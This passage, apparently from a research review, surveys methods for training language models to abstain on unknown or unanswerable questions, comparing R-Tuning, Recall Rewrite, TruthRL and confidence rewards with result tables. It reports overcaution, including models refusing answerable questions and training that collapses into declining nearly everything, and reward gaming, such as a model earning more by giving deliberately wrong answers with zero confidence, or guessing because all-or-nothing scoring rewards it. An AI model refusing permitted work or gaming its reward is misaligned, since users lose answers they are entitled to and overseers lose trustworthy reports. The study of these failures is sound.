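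$$w = \frac{5K + 1}{6}.$$

Questions that the model never gets right ($K = 0$) have one-sixth of the weight of those it always gets right. Only these questions get a special "I don't know" token, which follows the correct answer as a warning. A question that the model gets right once in five tries has a weight of one-third and keeps its plain answer.

The researchers compared the method with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2 3B, counting how many right and wrong answers came with the warning:

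| Test questions | R-Tuning, right answers flagged | R-Tuning, wrong answers flagged | Weighted, right answers flagged | Weighted, wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | 50.2% | 89.5% | 11.4% | 56.1% |
| Medical (MedQA) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 21.6% | 51.1% |
| Science (SciQ) | 44.4% | 73.7% | 3.7% | 22.2% |

The weighted model gave far fewer needless warnings, and its accuracy was within two percentage points of R-Tuning's. But it failed to warn about many more errors, including nearly four-fifths of its wrong answers on the science questions.

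Part of the change comes from giving the warning less weight in training. On HaluEval, 48% of the questions had a score of zero, but they carried only about 19% of the total weight. With equal weights, the model flagged 22.3% of its right answers instead of 11.4%. Better judging also helped, since the weighted model flagged 25.4% of its right answers when the researchers calculated the scores by exact text matching. That method gave 67% of the questions a score of zero, and many of the extra zeros probably came from correct answers that were worded differently.

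The warnings transferred unevenly to unanswerable questions:

| Test | R-Tuning, answerable flagged | R-Tuning, unanswerable flagged | Weighted, answerable flagged | Weighted, unanswerable flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 94.5% | 100% | 50.1% | 67.1% |
| Search queries with an invented noun | 87.8% | 95.4% | 47.1% | 66.8% |
| SelfAware | 87.0% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 16.2% |

Some of the flags on answerable questions were justified, because a small model gets many of those questions wrong. But both models flagged SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are about real things, less often than the answerable ones. Training on unknown facts had taught the models to warn when they could not recall a fact, which is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer.

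Another response to over-refusal is to drop the doubtful examples. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations $x$ whether it would answer a question correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and a question's distance from it is

$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters. The researchers kept only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the boundary. Questions on the known side kept their answers, and the others got "I don't know".

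For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this improved on R-Tuning for known questions without making the model worse at declining unknown ones. On SciQ, the F1 score for known questions rose from 69.9 to 81.9, while the score for unknown questions went from 58.2 to 58.5. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 77.3 to 80.9 for known questions and from 71.6 to 73.7 for unknown ones. Qwen3-8B improved on both kinds of question in TriviaQA, but its score for known questions in SciQ fell from 86.5 to 81.8. Training Qwen on the quarter closest to the boundary gave worse results than training on the farthest quarter, which supports Zhu's argument about conflicting labels.

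An and colleagues also varied the share of training questions that kept their answers, with the total fixed at 20,000. A larger share produced more right answers and more wrong ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate over-refusal and hallucination at the same time.

### Longer answers and unfamiliar claims

A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would discard useful material. Checking that every claim is true doesn't solve the problem either. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned the model on each set and graded its new biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports.

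The model's score rose from 39.1% to 55.4% when it could consult documents. But when writing from memory, the model fine-tuned on these document-based biographies scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for the one fine-tuned on biographies it had written from memory. The 2.2-point gap is small for a test of 183 people. The model fine-tuned on document-based biographies made about as many correct claims per biography as the other, but two more false ones. Training the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its own lowered its score much more, to 23.5%.

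FLAME therefore uses the model's own answers as training targets when an instruction calls for facts, and human answers for other instructions, such as requests for a story. A second stage trains the model to prefer its more factual answers. Models trained with both stages scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than models trained with the standard version of each stage. The weakness of the first stage is that it trains the model on the false claims in its own answers.

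In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) started from human answers instead. They split each answer into claims and used token probabilities to estimate how uncertain Llama 3.1 8B was about each one. Deleting the most uncertain quarter of the claims from the training answers made the fine-tuned model more truthful, but a judge model rated its answers less helpful.

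Limiting training to three epochs did not prevent the harm from unfamiliar claims in their experiment. When the researchers increased the amount of unedited data from a tenth of the dataset to all of it, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. More data made the model more truthful when the uncertain claims were deleted. The researchers did not test whether stopping even sooner would have reduced the harm.

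Wu and colleagues' main method, UNIT, leaves the answer intact and lists the uncertain claims at the end, much as R-Tuning adds "I am unsure" to a short answer. The lists were of little use for finding errors. Wu and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left out. The scores ranged from 50.5% to 54.7%, where chance is 50%. Even the best cut-off on their uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%, so the measure itself was poor at separating true claims from false ones.

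### Recall Rewrite

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues introduced Recall Rewrite, which tests whether the model can recall each claim. They applied it to 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, a collection of crowd-written conversations, and trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on the result.

Suppose a training answer says that the Commodore 64 went on sale in 1982. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, writes five differently worded questions about this claim, and Qwen answers each one twice. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For question $j$, let $e_j$ be the number of supporting answers and $d_j$ the number of contradicting ones. The claim counts as known if

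$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2.$$

A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. For example, the claim is known if Qwen says 1982 on three questions and 1983 on the other two, but unknown if it says 1982 on two and 1983 on three. The rule is fairly lenient, since a claim can pass with two supporting answers out of ten if most of the others are irrelevant rather than wrong.

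About 79% of the claims that depended on the model's knowledge passed. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer without the unknown claims, keeping its style and structure, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

Becker and colleagues compared the method with FLAME's first stage and with Wu's deletion of uncertain claims. They also tested Evidence Rewrite, which takes the model's own answers, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. Each fine-tuned model wrote biographies of the same 500 people:

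| Training answers | FActScore | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME, first stage | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Uncertain claims deleted | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

### How refusals inflate the score

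Recall Rewrite more than doubles the FActScore, but this version of the score counts every refusal as a fully supported biography. A model that refused all 500 requests would score 100. Without the refusals, the average for the biographies that the model did write is

$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4.$$

The same calculation gives 33.6 for the model trained on the original answers. The improvement in written biographies is therefore about 19 points, not 42. Some of those 19 points come from easier subjects, because almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model made false claims.

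Judging by the figures in the table, Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones. Wu's method, which deletes uncertain claims, left about 6,100 unsupported claims but kept nearly all the supported ones. Deleting claims this way may suit a researcher who will check every statement, while Recall Rewrite makes more sense when readers are likely to believe what they are told.

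The effect was smaller in a second model, OLMo 3 7B. Refusals rose from 3 to 120, the share of claims that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

Becker and colleagues also tested Qwen on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from UnknownBench. The precision and recall they report imply these refusal rates:

| Type of question | Original answers, unanswerable refused | Original answers, answerable refused | Recall Rewrite, unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite, answerable refused |
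|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 11.5% | 64.1% | 22.5% |
| Invented things | 43.9% | 11.7% | 66.3% | 26.6% |
| Search queries with an invented noun | 50.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite made the model better at telling invented things from real ones, but the model also refused many more answerable questions. For questions with false premises, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank slightly, from 45 points to 42. HCNR showed a similar pattern. Removing unknown facts from the training answers does not directly train a model to spot a false premise.

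The model also became more cautious about requests that did not depend on factual recall. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Becker and colleagues otherwise found no clear loss of general ability. Their main practical concern is that probing every claim is not feasible for large training sets without a more efficient approximation.

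Recall Rewrite also determines before training what the model knows, but if that assessment becomes outdated, it should do less harm than an outdated "I don't know" target. Deleting a claim the model could have handled only loses a training example, whereas an outdated "I don't know" teaches the model to decline a question it can answer. Deletion doesn't help, however, when the model is meant to learn the unknown claims.

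## Reasoning training that rewards only correct answers

Relabelling and rewriting change the answers a model learns to copy. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also go through reinforcement fine-tuning, where they are given no answers to copy. The tasks are usually mathematics or programming problems. A program checks each attempt and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

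### Why a guess never scores worse

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so answering "I don't know" never earns more than guessing.

Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Vempala and two co-authors formalised this argument in the 2025 paper behind Vempala's talk, and extended it from training to benchmarks. They compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher under all-or-nothing marking. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use such marking and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate each reply, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who tune their models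 to do well on these benchmarks are therefore selecting for guessing. Kalai and his co-authors want existing benchmarks to penalise errors, because they doubt that adding a few hallucination tests could outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and the other seven attempts less likely, treating the two abstentions just like the errors. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the pressure against abstention comes from problems the model solves some of the time.

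The training problems all have answers. On an unanswerable problem like the payphone problem, a guess and an abstention would both earn 0, so the reward would not favor guessing. Only an experiment can show whether a habit of guessing learned on solvable problems carries over to unanswerable ones.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

AbstentionBench, the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, has more than 35,000 questions of six kinds. The examples here are illustrations:

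| Kind of question | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2300? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why is human blood colourless? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is Bulgaria's prime minister? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is the sea nicer than the mountains? |
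| Underspecified context | The problem lacks a needed detail | The payphone problem |
| Underspecified intent | The request could mean several things | How far is Springfield? |

Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each reply abstains, and the main score is how often the tested model abstains when it should.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they came from: s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate. Like Li and Gu's Qwen3-4B, they often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

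Both reasoning models were fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, not trained directly with the all-or-nothing reward. R1 had learned from such rewards, so the two models may have copied its tendency not to abstain. Tülu 3 provides a more direct test because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the RLVR stage that followed reduced it. On questions with underspecified context, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of that kind.

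DeepSeek's own models show a similar difference. V3, a chat model, and R1, a reasoning model, were built on the same pre-trained base. *Abstain-R1* reports that V3 declined 31.2% of the unanswerable questions in a multiple-choice benchmark, while R1 declined 9.1%. R1 also wrongly declined fewer answerable questions (0.2% against 4.3%), so it was more likely to answer in general. But R1 was also worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question, because the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was 9 percentage points, compared with 27 for V3.

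Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on the reasoning model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining either. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on its average abstention. Li and Gu report much the same for newer Qwen3 reasoning models. Between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the share of solvable problems answered correctly rose from 84.7% to 92.1%, while the share of unanswerable problems that the model declined fell from 53.5% to 47.8%. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) likewise found that the larger of 20 open-weight models answered more accurately but were no more likely to abstain when they lacked an answer.

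An instruction in the prompt can restore much of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in ordinary and reasoning models by describing when not to answer. A two-sentence instruction raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on Li and Gu's unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 74.8%.

### Turning solvable problems into unsolvable ones

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models on 40,007 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and rewarded only correct answers. They measured abstention before and after training, and in every prompt they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

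They also had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unsolvable. It could delete a necessary fact, make a fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one original problem, the solver finds the average of the smallest numbers in all 1,000-element subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015. The average is 2016/1001, or 288/143 in lowest terms, and the answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 431. In the rewritten version, the subsets come from a set of "some positive integers", so the problem no longer has a single answer. If that set is 1 to 1000, the average is 1 and the answer is 2, but if it is 2 to 1001, the average is 2 and the answer is 3.

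After standard training, refusals fell in all four models. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems written by people before the training and 8% after it. In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. If the numbers start at 1, the erased number is 7. The unanswerable version leaves out the starting number, but the trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

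The models were already poor at declining before the training, so the habit it removed was weak. The count also included only replies with "I don't know" in the answer box, so it would have missed refusals worded differently.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and paid a reward of 1 for declining those:

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, standard | Qwen, 10% unsolvable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, standard | Llama, 10% unsolvable |
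|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Rewritten competition problems declined | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) correct | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| 2023 competition problems correct | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The new refusals far outnumbered the ones that standard training had removed. Both models' refusal rates levelled off within the first 50 of 200 training steps when at least 10% of the problems in the mix were unsolvable. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points, though in one case it fell by 10.

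Because the training problems were all mathematical, Song and colleagues take the factual results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The results don't establish this, because the tests had no answerable factual questions as a control. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems failed, so the training probably also rewarded the models for declining some problems they could have solved.

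### How many unsolvable problems to include

A short calculation shows why the share matters. Let $q$ be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unsolvable, and let $p$ be its chance of answering correctly if the problem is solvable. Under Song's reward, declining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)\,p$. Declining pays better when

$$p < \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

With no unsolvable problems in the data, $q$ is 0 and declining never earns more expected reward than answering. If the model can't distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, $q$ is the unsolvable share of the data. At 10%, declining earns more only when the model has less than an 11% chance of solving the problem if it is solvable. At 50%, declining earns more unless the model is certain to solve any solvable problem it is given. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, $q$ is close to 0 or 1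 and the share of unsolvable problems matters much less. A high share should therefore reduce correct answers most on problems where the model is unsure whether a solution exists.

Song and colleagues trained models with five different shares of unsolvable problems. At 1%, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B still declined fewer than 20% of unanswerable questions. It declined about 80% at a share of 10%, and about 95% at 30% and 50%. Its accuracy on solvable problems was about 55% when trained with no unsolvable problems and 45% when they made up half the training problems. A smaller mathematics model hardly declined more often at 10% and needed a share of 30% before it did.

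In *Omni-Persona*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that handles text, images and sound. The model gets profiles of several people and a clue, such as a face or a voice, and has to answer a question about the person who matches the clue. In about half the test questions, that person is missing from the profiles and the model should decline.

| Answerable to unanswerable examples in training | Correct when the person is present | Declined when the person is missing | Handled correctly overall |
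|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.0% | 39.6% | 36.7% |
| 1 to 0 | 43.0% | 0.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1 | 24.3% | 63.0% | 42.8% |

The last column shows what Oh and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, which does not involve confidence scores. For the two trained versions, it is calculated here from their other reported numbers. Training on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions gave the best overall result, but the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly fell by 9.7 percentage points from its level before training. When trained without unanswerable questions, the model almost never declined to answer.

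Oh and colleagues recommend 0.6 to 0.8 unanswerable examples for each answerable one. But their final version of the same model, trained with a ratio of 0.6, declined only 26.7% of questions about missing people, fewer than before training. Abstention also fell in the three other models they trained with rewards. Song's models needed a far smaller share of unanswerable examples, perhaps because a missing fact in a mathematics problem is easier to spot than a missing face or voice. The two studies also used different penalties for wrong answers and needless refusals, which can matter as much as the share of unanswerable examples.

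Abstain-R1 is a small model trained to decline unanswerable questions and say what is missing. Unsolvable problems made up about 30% of its reinforcement training data. It declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 4.4% for a version trained without unanswerable examples. But it also wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the other version, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 57.2%, compared with 67.5%. Thakur and colleagues later tested Abstain-R1 and two other models tuned to abstain. All three said they didn't know more often than the models they came from, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions. Their trade-offs between the two were at or near the best that ordinary models already achieved.

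The number of different examples seems to matter less than the training signal they provide. Qwen3-4B scored 86.6% overall after Li and Gu's ten updates on the payphone problem, compared with 82.8% after one pass through 1,120 mixed problems and 86.0% after one pass through 672 unanswerable ones. Two-fifths of the mixed problems were solvable and taught the model little, because on those it already behaved much like the prompted copy it was learning from. The choice of example mattered a great deal. Two intricate problems on which even the prompted copy rarely changed its behaviour gave an average of 67.5%, barely above the 66.9% before training. Li and Gu's method uses no reward, so a single problem might not be enough for RLVR.

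### Frontier models in 2026

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in October 2026, all at high reasoning effort. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice.

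The table shows five of the models. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the abstention rates and overall scores that the researchers report.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined after removal of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
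| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Reasoning models now differ too much in how often they abstain for a single rate to describe them all. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered almost every question, and more than two-fifths of its answers were wrong. ChatGPT Astra declined most questions, but when it answered one whose options included the correct answer, it was right about 90% of the time. Wilcox and colleagues count all those refusals as false abstentions, though many could equally be sensible responses to questions the model could not answer reliably.

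Even Astra did poorly when the right answer was removed from the options. It had chosen that answer on about 34 of every 100 questions, but after the removal it declined only 11 more and chose a wrong option on the other 23. The increase in abstention was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. No Arctic expert reviewed the questions, and some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible. The multiple-choice format may also encourage a model to pick the closest answer, which it might not do in an open conversation.

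Oh and colleagues found a severe version of the problem in Gemini 3.6 Flash. It declined only 9.2% of the questions about people missing from the profiles, and 4.5% when set to reason for longer. Longer reasoning also lowered its accuracy on answerable questions, from 60.1% to 51.2%. The researchers detected abstentions by searching for key phrases, so the true abstention rates may be somewhat higher.

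Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning switched on and off. Their unanswerable questions were about features that the Minecraft wiki first documented after the end of March 2025, too late for most of the models to have learned about them. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning significantly reduced admissions of ignorance in eight of the 13, by 14 percentage points on average, and increased them in none. With documents, the effect varied by model.

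Most of the lost admissions of not knowing became denials that the thing in question existed. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B reasoned that the game has no such item and answered zero. The item exists and provides four. The finding about reasoning changes if such denials are counted as abstentions rather than failures. Denying the premise is a good reply to a question about colourless blood, but here the premise was true and the model had no way to check it.

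## Rewarding a model for declining, and why such training can collapse

Song and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" only on problems that o3-mini had made unsolvable. A more general reward doesn't require labeling problems as unsolvable. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a fixed reward $r$ between the two for abstaining.

### When answering pays

If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average. Abstaining earns $r$, so answering pays when

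$$p > \frac{1 + r}{2}.$$

With $r = 0$ the threshold is 50%, and with $r = 0.4$ it is 70%. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.2 for answering, so it should answer when $r = 0$ and decline when $r = 0.4$. With $r = -1$, abstaining receives the same reward as an error, as it does under all-or-nothing rewards. On the payphone problem $p$ is 0, so declining receives a higher reward than answering for any $r$ above −1.

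A developer can also keep the reward for abstaining at 0 and raise the penalty for errors to $\lambda$. The threshold is then $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so with a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. These thresholds describe the best policy for a model that estimates its chance of being right accurately, but training may not lead a real model to that policy.

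### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used $r = 0$. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. Unlike an all-or-nothing reward, this reward makes GRPO favour an abstention over a wrong answer to the same question.

The table shows Llama's averages on the four datasets when it had to answer from memory. R-Tuning here means supervised training with "I don't know" as the target for every question the model had failed 256 times.

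| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, original answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL and R-Tuning declined about equally often, but TruthRL kept nearly all of the original model's right answers, while R-Tuning lost more than a third of them. Qwen lost more right answers under TruthRL than Llama did, falling from 22.7% to 18.6%. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, TruthRL reduced its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary model that uses a confidence threshold to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL.

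Wei and colleagues also varied $r$, again on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the reward, as the formula predicts. Between the last two rows, the model declined about ten more questions per 100 and gave six fewer right answers, so it had been getting roughly 63% of those extra questions right, which is between the two thresholds. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits the formula less well. Right answers fell by only about one for every eight extra abstentions, so the model trained with −0.5 was still answering questions that even a 25% threshold should have ruled out.

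Wei and colleagues conclude that $r = 0$ is the best setting, but they judge it by right answers minus wrong ones, the same scale the reward uses when $r = 0$. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with $r = 0.5$ would score higher, 51.6 against 49.2.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a full point for abstaining on the questions it had failed 256 times before training. This made the results slightly worse. They attribute this to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Relabelled supervised data has the same problem. The plain reward avoids it by scoring what the model can do at the time.

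### How the model can end up declining everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (August 2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, training that rewards a model for declining makes it drift towards declining every question, including those it would almost certainly get right.

Their argument starts from a simplified model that first decides whether to answer and then, if so, what to say. Let $a$ be its probability of answering a question and $v$ the corresponding log-odds, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The average reward for answering is $m = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$. Training then changes $v$ at the rate

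$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value and $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty towards the original model.

Suppose the penalty for errors is 4.5 and the training set has four hard questions, each with a 25% chance of a right answer, for every easy one with a 95% chance. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.7, so answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question. If the model had a separate $v$ for each question, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the rest. But in a real network, many questions share the parameters that control whether to answer, so training on the hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

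As $a$ approaches zero, the factor $a(1-a)$ does too, and learning slows almost to a stop. In practice, if all the sampled replies to a question are abstentions, they all earn 0, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. When the probability of answering is 0.1%, a group of eight replies consists entirely of abstentions 99.2% of the time. The model then almost never answers even easy questions, so it rarely earns the reward that would train it to answer them.

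The KL penalty should pull the model back toward answering, but this pull is also proportional to $a(1-a)$, so it weakens as the model stops answering. Suppose the model originally answered 88% of questions. As its answer rate falls from 10% to 0.01%, the distance $v_0 - v$ grows less than threefold while $a(1-a)$ shrinks by a factor of 900, so the pull weakens more than 300-fold. The total penalty for never answering is also small. It is $\log(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1, which at a typical weight of 0.01 subtracts only 0.02 points per question, whereas answering everything loses 2.4 points per question.

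The penalty's effect depends on the order of the two models in the KL divergence. Reinforcement fine-tuning normally uses $\text{KL}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}})$, which gives little weight to replies the model has stopped producing. Kaplan's self-distillation and SEAT use the reverse, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$, which grows without limit as the model's probability of answering approaches zero. By Che and colleagues' formula, the reversed penalty would keep the model answering, but only about 0.4% of the time in the example above.

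The problem is easy to miss during training because the average reward starts well below zero and rises towards it, as it would if the model were improving. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, which is why they call the result a collapse law.

GRPO complicates this because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If seven replies out of eight are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. So once answers become rare, the size of the penalty no longer matters, and the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. Training then pushes the model back towards answering questions where its chance of being right is between those two figures, which the developer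 wanted it to decline.

### Evidence for the collapse

Che and colleagues tested the argument on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with trivia questions and a penalty of 4.5. Four-fifths of the training questions were hard for the model, with 15% to 35% accuracy, and it got the rest right at least 90% of the time. The first token of each reply had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

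On 500 easy questions held out from training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so the training had caused extreme over-refusal without erasing the facts.

A control run shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers kept those questions in the data but removed their effect on the reward, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. They also measured how strongly each part of the training was pushing on the collapsed model. The reward's push was exactly zero and the KL penalty's was below 0.000000001, while the reward's push in the control run was 108.

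In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, and its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates. It then recovered, and by the end it answered most of the easy questions. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long. Few practitioners would continue a run that had answered almost no questions for 6,000 updates.

Che and colleagues demonstrate the collapse convincingly, but only in a set-up they designed to meet their conditions. An ordinary chat model generates its reply from its whole vocabulary and can decline halfway through a sentence, after it has started to reason. Nobody has shown the same collapse with free-form refusals, or outside the Qwen family.

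### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

The researchers' repair removes the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2.$$

The squared term, the Brier score, is best on average when $c$ equals the true probability that the answer is right. The deployer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Because the model always answers, every reply can be graded as right or wrong, and training cannot run out of differences to learn from.

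Setting the correctness bonus $\alpha$ above 1 ensures that a model can't increase its expected reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Without the bonus, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports its confidence honestly receives an average reward of 0.79, but it could receive 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that training on the Brier score alone reduced a model's accuracy from 9.3% to zero and its calibration error from 0.51 to 0.05. Calibration error fell because the model reported almost no confidence in its answers, which were nearly always wrong. Some modified rewards instead raised accuracy to 18% or 20%.

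In Che and colleagues' test, with $\alpha = 2$, the small Qwen model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%. With the larger model, coverage reached 98% in a single run. A simple probe on the model's activations produced the confidence figures, so it is still unclear whether the repair works when a model states its confidence in words.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combined a reward for correctness with one for accurate confidence, and found that models rewarded for abstaining were less well calibrated. An abstention reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold for answering. The paper also warns that a model that learns to decline hard questions may never get better at them.

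### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL's models did not end up declining everything, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. First, TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so it makes no difference that GRPO replaces the intended penalty with 1. Second, training collapses only if answering every question loses points on average, which may not happen with selected questions or when the model has documents to consult.

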